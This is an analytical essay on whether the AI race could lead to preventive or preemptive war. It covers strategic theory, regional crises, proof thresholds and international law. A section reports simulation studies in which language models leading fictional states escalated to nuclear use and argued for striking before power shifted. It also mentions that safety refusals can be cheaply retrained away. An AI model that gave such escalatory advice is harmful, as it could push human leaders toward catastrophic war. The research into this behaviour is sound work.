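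The timeline is the weakest part of Pimpale's case. He estimates that an attacker would need two to five years after achieving a sufficient lead. Nothing public suggests that the United States is years ahead, so its lead would have to grow. It might, if AI speeds up the development of better AI, but China would have the same years to catch up or steal the technology. (Stokes advises the United States to prepare to do the same if China gets AGI first.) China would also have time to notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit, though Pimpale suggests that a state could disguise space weapons as data centres.

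Pimpale set his scenario in the mid-2030s, when he expected AI to do most computer programming, but AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The software and design work could therefore speed up sooner than he expected. The attacker would still have to build and launch the hardware and run experiments at sea, and Pimpale notes that slow experiments would eventually limit even an infinitely capable AI.

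On this evidence, a disarming capability within the next few years looks unlikely, and a gradual loss of military strength looks more plausible than a sudden one. But Karl Mueller argues in the Kreps and Brundage collection that a leader who wrongly thought a rival was about to become capable of a disarming first strike might still attack to prevent it.

### How likely a preventive war is

Mueller nevertheless thinks a major war over AI is improbable. He, Zachary Burdette, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak wrote *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2025. They consider preventive war as one possible route to such a war and rate it unlikely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place the article at the low end of expert estimates and Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end. Hendrycks's group proposed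 MAIM, a regime in which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

The preventive war condition helps explain why Burdette and his colleagues could be right. To attack, a government would have to expect a large and rapid fall in its power, think that an attack could prevent it, and expect to survive the response. Any doubt about whether the fall will come reduces its expected size. The more distant the threat, the more attractive it is to spend on catching up instead.

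The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's theory to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that secrecy and, above all, the commitment problem create a significant risk of war before advanced AI arrives. The theory can support either view because it specifies how large a shift in power would have to be to lead to war, but not how large a shift AI will cause. The low estimate of the risk seems better founded for now, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and neither is years ahead in AI. That estimate would need revising if one of them found a reliable way to track submarines, or if AI progress became much more sudden.

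Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro add a reason why a visible threat might not end in war. In an abstract that Monteiro reproduces in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, they argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state can choose not to make. If rivals could see the investment clearly, they would attack to stop it. The state would foresee this and not invest, so there would be no war. War therefore requires some uncertainty about what the state is doing.

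AI fits this argument badly because American companies build data centres to make money, and any military advantage is partly a by-product. To avoid provoking China, Washington would have to stop investment that it did not order and that much of the US economy now depends on. Beijing might doubt that any threat could make Washington do that. A government could more easily give up a particular military use of AI, such as a programme to track submarines, but its rival would find it harder to see whether it had done so.

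### Promising not to use a lead

A state that is going to pull ahead anyway could try to solve the commitment problem directly by convincing its rival that it will not exploit its lead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as a credible commitment not to trample.

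They see two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that restrains the United States today may not restrain it much once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that even a sincere promise may not last, because intentions can change after an election or as power makes leaders more ambitious.

Patell and Guest test different kinds of promise with a game in which the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. The leader sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to launch a preventive war. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

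Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 from trampling its rival, a restrained leader would gain nothing from it, and a preventive war would set either of them back by 20. The leader might try to prove its good faith by spending money it can't get back. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also gain 100 later. Since an aggressive leader would pay any sum that a restrained one would, the rival can't use the payment to tell which kind it faces. Promises of fixed future payments fail for the same reason.

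A penalty that the leader suffers only if it breaks its promise can work, but in this example it must be at least 100. The usual penalty is damage to the leader's reputation, which is probably too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Foreign governments usually punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a state that dominated the world would no longer need their cooperation.

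Patell and Guest therefore prefer a refundable deposit. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Chips suit this better than money because the United States could leave them there indefinitely and still benefit from them. If it deposited money, it could wait to get the money back and then attack.

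But the deposit would have to be worth more than world domination, and an AI-driven economy might soon make even a huge deposit look small. An aggressive leader could also try to recover the chips by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike two countries at once, but that seems a minor difficulty for a state that can disarm a nuclear power. Deposits may be more useful against a limited advantage than against the decisive one they are meant for.

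The rival must also consider that intentions can change, because even a perfectly honest signal describes only the current leadership. In the game, the rival attacks if the chance that a restrained leader becomes aggressive is greater than the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from being trampled. If being trampled would be ten times as bad for the rival as a war, it attacks at any chance above 10%. The United States would find it hard to keep the risk that low, because any American promise would have to survive a presidential election every four years. Nuclear weapons raise the threshold by making a preventive war worse. If the war would be 80% as bad as being trampled, the rival would tolerate a risk of up to 80%.

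The leader could go further and make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or systems that refuse to use those abilities even when the government asks. This would remove the commitment problem completely, because the leader would no longer be making a promise it could break.

Nobody knows how to guarantee to China that American AI systems will refuse to design weapons. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to comply. China would have to verify how every known American system behaves and be sure that there are no secret ones. A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same restrictions.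 Requiring every successor to inherit the restrictions would prevent the latter, but developers would then be unable to correct any mistakes in the original restrictions.

Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack raise similar problems. China would have to believe that the United States could not remove the restriction, and that most of the American arsenal had it. The owner would also have an incentive to fool the sensors so that it could unlock its weapons for a first strike, while the enemy would have an incentive to fool them so that the weapons stayed locked during its own first strike. A restriction on where a missile can fly is simpler, because the missile only has to determine its own position.

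Patell and Guest also suggest weaker measures that need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, or give Congress more information about secret weapons programmes. It could also require the president to consult Congress before any first strike. Presidents have often avoided such limits. The Trump administration held that it did not need congressional approval for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, though some members of Congress disagreed. New rules could backfire if China took them as a sign that a new AI-derived weapon was close.

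These weaker measures could still be enough if the rival is unsure that it faces a decisive threat. Suppose China thinks there is a 40% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get that advantage first, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it against China. Together these give a 12% chance that China would face such an attack. If new safeguards reduced the last estimate from 60% to 40%, the total would fall to 8%, below the 10% at which China would attack in the earlier example. China might also expect to catch up in a few years, in which case the promise would only have to last until then.

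Fearon suggested that a rising state can reduce its rival's reason to attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, a remedy that does not depend on promises about the future. European powers did something like this when a state that gained territory let the others gain some too. The equivalent in AI would be to share chips or models until neither country expected to fall far behind. That would reduce the motive for a preventive war, but it would also strengthen a rival that might then win the race. American export controls are intended to keep China behind, and the more they succeed, the larger the shift in power that China has to fear.

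## Striking first in a crisis: military AI and regional rivals

When a shift in power is still years away, a government has time to bargain, buy more weapons or gather better evidence. In a crisis, it may have only hours or minutes, and it fears that its rival is about to attack. Two governments that would both prefer peace can still go to war because each fears that waiting would let the other strike first.

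### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

If a householder takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar, either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, even though both would like the burglar to leave quietly. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether the same fear could push two rational governments into war.

Let *p* be the chance that a rival is about to attack. If the attack is coming, a state that goes first avoids damage *D*. If it isn't coming, the state has started a war that would not otherwise have happened, at a cost of *W*. Striking first is the better choice when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or:

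*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If *W* is 50 and *D* is 10, the state should strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 83%. If *D* rises to 50, the threshold falls to 50%. A government that put the chance at 60% would wait in the first case and strike in the second. When the chance is 5%, *D* must be more than 19 times *W* to justify a strike, so preemption rarely makes sense outside a serious crisis.

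In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), Schelling showed that between calculating players, mutual fear adds nothing to the risk of war until the chance that one side will attack anyway crosses a threshold, after which it makes war certain. In his example, *W* and *D* are equal, so the threshold is 50%. Suppose each state has a 20% chance of attacking for no good reason, perhaps by mistake, and both know it. Neither has enough reason to strike first, so neither needs to worry about the other's fear, and the risk from each stays at 20%. But if the figure for one state is 80%, its rival should strike first. The dangerous state can work this out, so it should attack too.

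Warning systems can bring back the gradual spiral. A system may mistake a seagull for a bomber or the reverse, and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real one. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to adjust its own system in the same way. Schelling suggested that the richer state might pay to improve its enemy's warning system. A state could also benefit from visibly limiting its own ability to launch a surprise attack, because its rival would have less reason to strike first.

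### How AI could change the calculation

Military AI would raise *D* if it made a first strike more effective. Suppose a country has 50 mobile missile launchers and its rival can find and destroy 60% of them, leaving 20. If AI that searches satellite images raised that share to 95%, two or three would survive. The attacker would avoid nearly all retaliation by striking first, and the defender could lose nearly all its launchers by waiting. A country with 1,000 launchers would still have 50 left, so the same technology is more destabilising between states with small arsenals.

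AI could also lower *D*. Better warning would give crews time to move their launchers, and software could control convincing decoys or plan routes that are hard to predict. The net effect is uncertain, and it may differ between two rivals if only one has good satellites. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), published before the current generation of models, listed surveillance, command systems and decision-making among the ways military AI could raise the risk of war.

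The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI could shorten the time available for decisions. That would leave governments less time to check warnings of an attack. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack. Its sensor detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. An alarm would raise the government's estimate to 67%. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality then detected nothing, the estimate would drop to 17%. With *W* and *D* both at 50, the government would strike after the first alarm unless it had time for the second check. With *D* at 10, it would not strike on the first alarm alone.

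AI might give leaders some extra time to decide in a crisis by comparing data from many sensors in seconds. But agreement between two checks is much weaker evidence if both rely on the same satellite or the same faulty model, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

### India and Pakistan

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck what it called terrorist sites across the border, and four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks followed. After diplomacy that included the United States, the two armies agreed to a ceasefire in a call over their hotline. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found that the fighting went beyond earlier limits in geographic reach and the weapons used.

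Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni said the Indian Army had trained an AI system on 26 years of data about Pakistani military movements, according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*. The system combined this with live data to predict, with "94 percent accuracy", where a particular gun or missile unit would be on the border. Sahni said AI had shortened the time between finding a target and hitting it, with a human still involved. In Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), he said AI tools, including small language models, had also helped to assess threats and review the previous three hours of fighting.

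These are the army's own claims, and the 94% is hard to interpret without knowing how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate. The figure also applies to units near the border, and it is conjecture that similar software could find nuclear launchers hidden deep inside Pakistan. But Pakistan doesn't need proof to worry about this, and because it has only about 170 warheads, losing one would matter more to it than to a superpower.

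During the conflict, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Nur Khan airbase, near Pakistan's capital. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the Pakistani prime minister, said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile might be nuclear (NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025)).

 

A BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound and takes about five minutes to cover 300 kilometres, so those seconds were presumably the time left after radar detected it. Sanaullah is a politician with reason to stress the danger, and *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* treats his figure as unverified. It still argues that fast missiles able to carry nuclear or conventional warheads leave too little time for deliberate decisions. An accident in March 2022 had already shown the risk. India fired an unarmed BrahMos into Pakistan by mistake and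 took two days to admit it, but Pakistan did not retaliate.

Pakistan's nuclear practices probably made the moment at Nur Khan less dangerous than it sounds. Pakistan keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, but according to an article from the Arms Control Association, it reportedly stores warheads separately from their delivery systems. If it was still storing them separately, it could not have launched a nuclear missile within seconds. This safeguard would weaken if Pakistan, fearing that India could find its weapons in storage, assembled them early in a crisis. India might then detect the assembly through surveillance and mistake it for preparations to attack.

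For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from the two countries. She concluded that both sides took greater conventional risks because they saw little incentive to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control escalation. AI that makes conventional strikes faster and more accurate could strengthen that confidence without making it more justified.

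### The two Koreas

North and South Korea have both said publicly that they may strike on warning of an attack. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but under a strategy called Kill Chain, its forces would try to destroy North Korean missiles when a launch appeared imminent. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law permits nuclear use if an attack on its leadership or nuclear forces seems imminent. It also calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system.

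Both *D* and *W* are enormous here. Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border, and a single warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people there. But a mistaken strike could cause the nuclear attack it was meant to prevent. If *D* and *W* were about equal, the threshold would be near 50%, far lower than most people would want for such a decision.

South Korea launched five military reconnaissance satellites between 2023 and 2025, and its defence plans call for using AI to analyse sensor data faster. North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. AI might find North Korea's mobile launchers reliably enough for Kill Chain to work, but this is conjecture. Solid-fuel missiles don't have to be fuelled before launch, which leaves less time to find the launchers. If Pyongyang came to believe that South Korea could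 find the launchers, it would have a reason to disperse its missiles sooner or give local commanders authority to fire them.

### Israel and Iran

Israel and Iran are about 1,000 kilometres apart at their closest, so a ballistic missile takes roughly ten minutes or more to arrive. Of the two, only Israel has nuclear weapons, though it has never confirmed this. The Israeli and US strikes on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 were largely preventive, but the fight over Iran's conventional missiles followed the logic of preemption. Israel hunted the launchers to stop them from firing and said it had disabled about half of them. Iran therefore had a reason to fire before it lost the rest.

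Israeli officials told the Associated Press that AI had helped them sift intelligence and choose targets for the campaign against Iran. Reporters at +972 Magazine had earlier described Israeli systems that suggested people and buildings to attack in Gaza, though the army said human analysts checked the targets. Nobody outside Israel's armed forces can say how much AI contributed to the Iran campaign compared with spies, smuggled drones and control of the air. Claims that AI made the strikes possible or made Israel more willing to launch them would be conjecture.

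### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control over nuclear use. But language models could influence the people in control by summarising intelligence or drafting options, so researchers have tested how the models behave in simulated crises.

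*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, describes an early experiment. Copies of the same model led eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases arms races ended in nuclear use. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are long out of date.

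In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated 21 crises between two invented nuclear powers, each led by one of three more recent models. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation in the 14 times it led a country.

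| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three cases, and two of them were simulated accidents. Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one to represent an accident, and this turned two severe choices by GPT-5.2 into full nuclear war. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. In the third case, Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

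Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

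In every game about a shift in power, the models also produced arguments for acting before the balance changed. These resemble arguments for preventive war, but they are weak evidence that the models would produce them unprompted, because the scenario included a statement that the opportunity might not come again.

Jensen and colleagues used a much larger and simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models each resulting question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Every model recommended actual use in less than 2% of answers, far below the rates in Payne's games. The tests aren't directly comparable, because Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns, while Jensen's answered one multiple-choice question at a time.

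The average rate of nuclear recommendations depended heavily on which country the model advised. It was 31% for North Korea and 20% for Pakistan. The United States had the lowest rate, about 10%, followed by Israel and India. Jensen and colleagues don't treat this as proof of bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the differences may be appropriate.

The answers also varied between runs. Only 43% of the escalation questions got the same answer in all five runs, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The study had no human experts for comparison, and all its questions were in English. The models also could not ask for more information, which is often the best response to an uncertain warning.

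The models' answers on arms control also differed. GLM chose not to cooperate with agreements in 72% of answers, while ERNIE chose to cooperate in 59%. Some of the refusals may have occurred because the models had only two options. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions.

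### What this means for leaders who take advice from AI

None of these experiments shows what a president or general would do with a model's advice. An adviser can bring on a preemptive strike without recommending one, by raising the leader's estimate of *p*. If the threshold is 50%, raising the estimate from 40% to 60% changes the decision. Payne's models often predicted their opponents well but failed badly when a deadline changed an opponent's behaviour. A leader who had come to trust such forecasts while a crisis was moving slowly might rely on them even more near a deadline, when they were least accurate.

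People vary in how readily they follow a machine's recommendations. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to trust it too much, while those with the least were slightly wary of it. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so senior officials might behave differently.

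Consistently wrong advice might be more dangerous than unstable advice, because staff can detect instability by asking the same question several times. In Jensen's escalation scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often. Repeating the question would have made its advice look more reliable without making it safer, and in a crisis that lasts minutes there may be no time to ask anyone else.

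## How much proof a state needs before it strikes

A government that fears an attack within hours acts on warnings of that attack, but a government considering a preventive strike needs evidence that its rival is building a capability it could use later. Such a buildup is slower and harder to see. Intelligence agencies can rarely be certain about it, so leaders have to decide how likely the threat must be before they attack. This minimum probability is the state's proof threshold.

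### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a government suspects that its rival has a dangerous secret programme. Ignoring a real programme would cost the government *L*. A strike costs *C*, which includes any retaliation. If the programme turns out not to exist, the strike costs a further *F*, because the attacker loses allies and makes an enemy for nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the programme is real. Waiting then costs *pL* on average, and a strike that is sure to work costs *C* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Striking is cheaper when:

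*p* > (*C* + *F*) / (*L* + *F*)

This is Schelling's condition for preemption in different notation. His *W*, the harm from an unnecessary war, is *C* + *F*, and his *D*, the damage avoided by going first, is *L* − *C*.

If *C* and *F* are both 20 and *L* is 100, the threshold is 33%. If *L* is 1,000, it falls to 4%. Two governments with the same intelligence could therefore disagree about whether to strike because one fears the threat more. But the harm from striking matters just as much. If *L* stays at 1,000 and *C* rises to 500, the threshold rises to 51%.

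For AI, *p* depends on more than whether a programme exists. Suppose American leaders think there is a 40% chance that AGI would give China a decisive strategic advantage, and a 60% chance that China would then use that advantage against them. Even if they were certain that China was about to build AGI, *p* would be only 24%. That is far above a threshold of 4% but below one of 33%. More spying on data centres could not raise *p*, because the remaining doubts are about what AGI can do and what Chinese leaders would want.

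### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, the government should treat it "as a certainty, in terms of our response", and added that the question was "not about our analysis". Suskind read the passage aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview about his book, *The One Percent Doctrine*.

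A proof threshold of 1% can be reasonable. If *C* and *F* are both 20, it is the right threshold when *L* is about 4,000, or 200 times *C*. A nuclear explosion in an American city could easily be that much worse than a raid on a terrorist camp. Cheney also spoke of a response, which need not be an attack. Tenet soon flew to Islamabad to press Pakistan's president about the scientists, and a visit like that is worth making even if the danger is very unlikely.

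Cheney's rule mistakenly treats a 1% chance as a certainty, regardless of how much harm the response would do. If *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 500, a strike would be justified if the threat were certain. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is 10 from waiting and about 520 from striking. A government that applied the rule consistently would also have to treat a 1% chance of nuclear retaliation as a certainty, which would rule out the strike.

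Critics objected in 2006 that the rule lowered the standard of evidence. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2006) described it as a departure from prevailing norms because it required only a suspicion of hostile intentions. In *Who's Counting*, the mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006) quotes Suskind's remark that the bar for evidence was so low that "the word itself almost didn't apply". Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not treat every 1% threat as certain. Since almost anything has a 1% chance of happening, the doctrine let officials choose which threats to act on and ignore analysis they disliked.

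Unlike al-Qaeda, China could answer an American raid with missiles. *C* includes the harm from retaliation, so it may be nearly as large as *L* when the target is a nuclear power. If *C* were 90% of *L*, the threshold for striking would be at least 90%, however severe the threat was.

The strike may also fail. If it works with probability *s*, the threshold becomes (*C* + *F*) / (*sL* + *F*). The table shows some results with *F* at 20.

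| Loss from ignoring a real threat (*L*) | Cost of striking (*C*) | Chance the strike works (*s*) | Proof threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 100% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 100% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 100% |

In the last row, a strike would only break even if the threat were certain to be real. The formula also covers a strike that delays a programme without ending it, with *s* as the share of the loss that the delay prevents. For AI that share could be small, because most of the researchers would survive the bombing of a data centre, and copies of the model would probably exist elsewhere.

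The formula leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. Suppose *L* is 1,000, *C* and *F* are 20, and *p* is 10%, well above the 4% threshold. Striking now means an average loss of 38. If another month of intelligence work would show whether the programme is real, the government could wait and strike only if it is. Waiting is better as long as the chance of losing the opportunity to strike during that month is below about 37%. If *p* were 50%, that chance would have to be below about 4%.

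Leaders who believe a rival is weeks from a decisive breakthrough will be unwilling to wait, even if their evidence is poor. The belief that time is short therefore matters at least as much as the belief that the programme exists, and intelligence agencies should have to support both beliefs with evidence.

### When the rival may be hiding something

A suspected state chooses whether to start a programme, and its choice depends on what it expects its rival to notice. The discussion so far has left out this choice and treated *p* as a fixed fact that spies try to estimate. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models the state's choice together with its rival's choice of whether to attack. In the model, the threat of attack deters investments that the rival can see, but a state that can invest in secret may try to finish a weapon before its rival notices. The rival knows this and may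 attack without conclusive evidence.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a rival can end up attacking a state that has done nothing. A suspected state loses 40 if it chooses to arm in secret, gains 100 if it finishes, and loses 50 if its rival attacks, whether or not it has armed. The rival has a 30% chance of finding a real programme and never raises a false alarm. It attacks any programme it finds, and the attack stops the programme.

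If the rival never attacked without evidence, arming would be worth 15 on average, so the suspected state would arm. If the rival always attacked, the suspected state would gain nothing by arming, and the rival would then have no reason to attack. In the only equilibrium, both states randomize. With *C* and *F* at 20 and *L* at 100, the suspected state arms 42% of the time. When the rival finds nothing, it still attacks 27% of the time, and two-thirds of those attacks hit a state that has not armed.

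If *L* is 1,000, the suspected state arms only about 6% of the time, because its rival will tolerate much less risk. Yet the rival still attacks 27% of the time when it finds nothing, and 96% of those attacks are now mistakes. The overall chance of a mistaken war rises from 16% to 26%, even though secret programmes are much rarer. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective a preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

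Better monitoring helps both states. In this example, once the chance of finding a real programme exceeds 40%, a state no longer gains by arming, and its rival has no reason to attack when it finds nothing. The suspected state may still refuse inspectors to protect other secrets, and its rival may take the refusal as evidence of guilt.

Whether a weak signal justifies a strike depends on the threshold, meaning how likely a secret programme must be before the state will act. Suppose a government puts the chance of a secret programme at 2%, then picks up a signal that is three times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't. Its estimate rises to about 6%. That would justify a strike at a threshold of 4%, but reaching a threshold of 33% would take a signal about 25 times as likely if the programme exists.

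Finding nothing may not reassure a worried government. Suppose it starts with a 10% estimate that a rival has a secret programme, and would strike at anything above 4%. If its spies would find only 30% of real programmes, a fruitless search lowers the estimate to 7%, which is still high enough to strike. If they would find 90%, the estimate falls to 1%. A rival that is good at keeping secrets can therefore be attacked even when it has no secret programme.

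*Peaceful Uncertainty* gives a reason to expect fewer wars than most models of the commitment problem predict. Those models assume that states know a shift in power is coming, but real governments have to estimate it from past and present capabilities. When the model includes that uncertainty, commitment problems still cause wars, but less often, because a state that doubts power will shift has less reason to attack. This is compatible with the result that a state can attack by mistake when it is unsure what a feared rival is hiding. An AI race involves both kinds of uncertainty, and which matters more probably depends on how sudden leaders expect progress to be.

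### What the law requires

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution. States can also act in self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, even if the model is dangerous, so a strict reading of Article 51 gives no basis for a preventive strike on an AI programme.

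Lawyers who think a state may sometimes use force before it is attacked usually start from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. British forces crossed the Niagara River in 1837 and burned the boat. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A state that fears losing an AI race can hardly meet this test, because it has other means, such as spending more on its own programme, and may have months to deliberate. The harm it fears would also come only after its rival finished the system, gained an advantage from it and decided to attack.

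The International Court of Justice has asked for strong evidence even when a state says that an attack has already happened. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the United States justified its support for Nicaraguan rebels as the collective defence of El Salvador, where it said Nicaragua was arming insurgents. The Court did not find enough convincing evidence to hold Nicaragua's government responsible for the weapons that arrived after early 1981. It also ruled that supplying weapons to rebels is not in itself an armed attack. Acquiring a capability that might be used later is an even weaker justification for force. The Court left open whether a state may respond to an imminent attack, because neither side had raised the question.

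In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States had to justify destroying Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. The International Court of Justice put the burden of proof on the United States. It found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and therefore insufficient. It also doubted that attacking the platforms was necessary for self-defence. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the Court had never said what standard of proof it was applying, so the judgment can't be translated into a required probability.

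A government that bombed an AI programme would have a harder case to prove. Satellite images and intercepted messages might show that a training run was under way, but not that an attack would follow. To persuade a court, the government might also have to reveal how it got its intelligence. The more a state fears a threat, the less evidence it needs for a strike to be rational, but the International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 that exceptionally grave charges need more certainty.

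Armed forces have already bombed data centres, but in a war that had begun for other reasons. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates the next day, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, and a third in Bahrain was damaged soon afterwards, apparently by a drone that hit nearby. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. Once a war is under way, the legality of striking a building depends on whether it contributes to military action and whether destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A data centre that serves an army might meet both conditions, but that does not give any state the right to start a war over it.

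Defenders of anticipatory force reply that Article 51 calls self-defence an "inherent" right, so the Charter preserved an older right that already covered imminent attacks. They also want to define imminence more broadly. The Bush administration argued in its 2002 National Security Strategy that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", even if the time and place of the attack remain uncertain. This is close to saying that a larger *L* should lower the standard of proof.

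Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more careful version in 2012. He wrote that imminence should depend partly on how probable and how large an attack is, and on whether the defender will have another chance to stop it. These factors are for judging an attack that somebody is planning, and evidence that an AI programme will soon make a rival able to attack does not show that the rival intends to. The last factor would otherwise seem to fit an AI programme well, since a state that waited until its rival had a decisive advantage might never be able to defend itself.

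A right to strike before a rival's lead in AI became decisive would apply to every state. The United States is ahead, so the right would at present favour Chinese attacks on American data centres. In 2004 a UN panel of senior statesmen objected to preventive force in general on the same ground: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." The panel accepted force against imminent attacks, but wanted states with evidence of a more distant threat to take that evidence to the Security Council. The United States and China can each veto Council action, so the Council would probably do nothing about either country's AI programme. Defenders of preventive force therefore find the panel's answer unsatisfactory.

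### The proposal to study strikes on China

*Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes that CNAS published on 27 August 2026, recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would decide at what point to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and how. The report considers diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, including strikes on data centres before China has finished the system. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He compared this to the approach of earlier policymakers, who learned how nuclear weapons worked and then based policy on that knowledge.

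Some headlines made this sound like a call for war. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) is accurate, but readers who miss the word "consider" could misread it that way. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". He also thought that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He called military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

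William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, objected that any strike on Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. He also called it the "height of recklessness" to attack them over how China might use them in future. The first objection is about *C* and the second is about *p*, which is harder to answer because no intelligence agency can observe a decision that Chinese leaders have not yet made.

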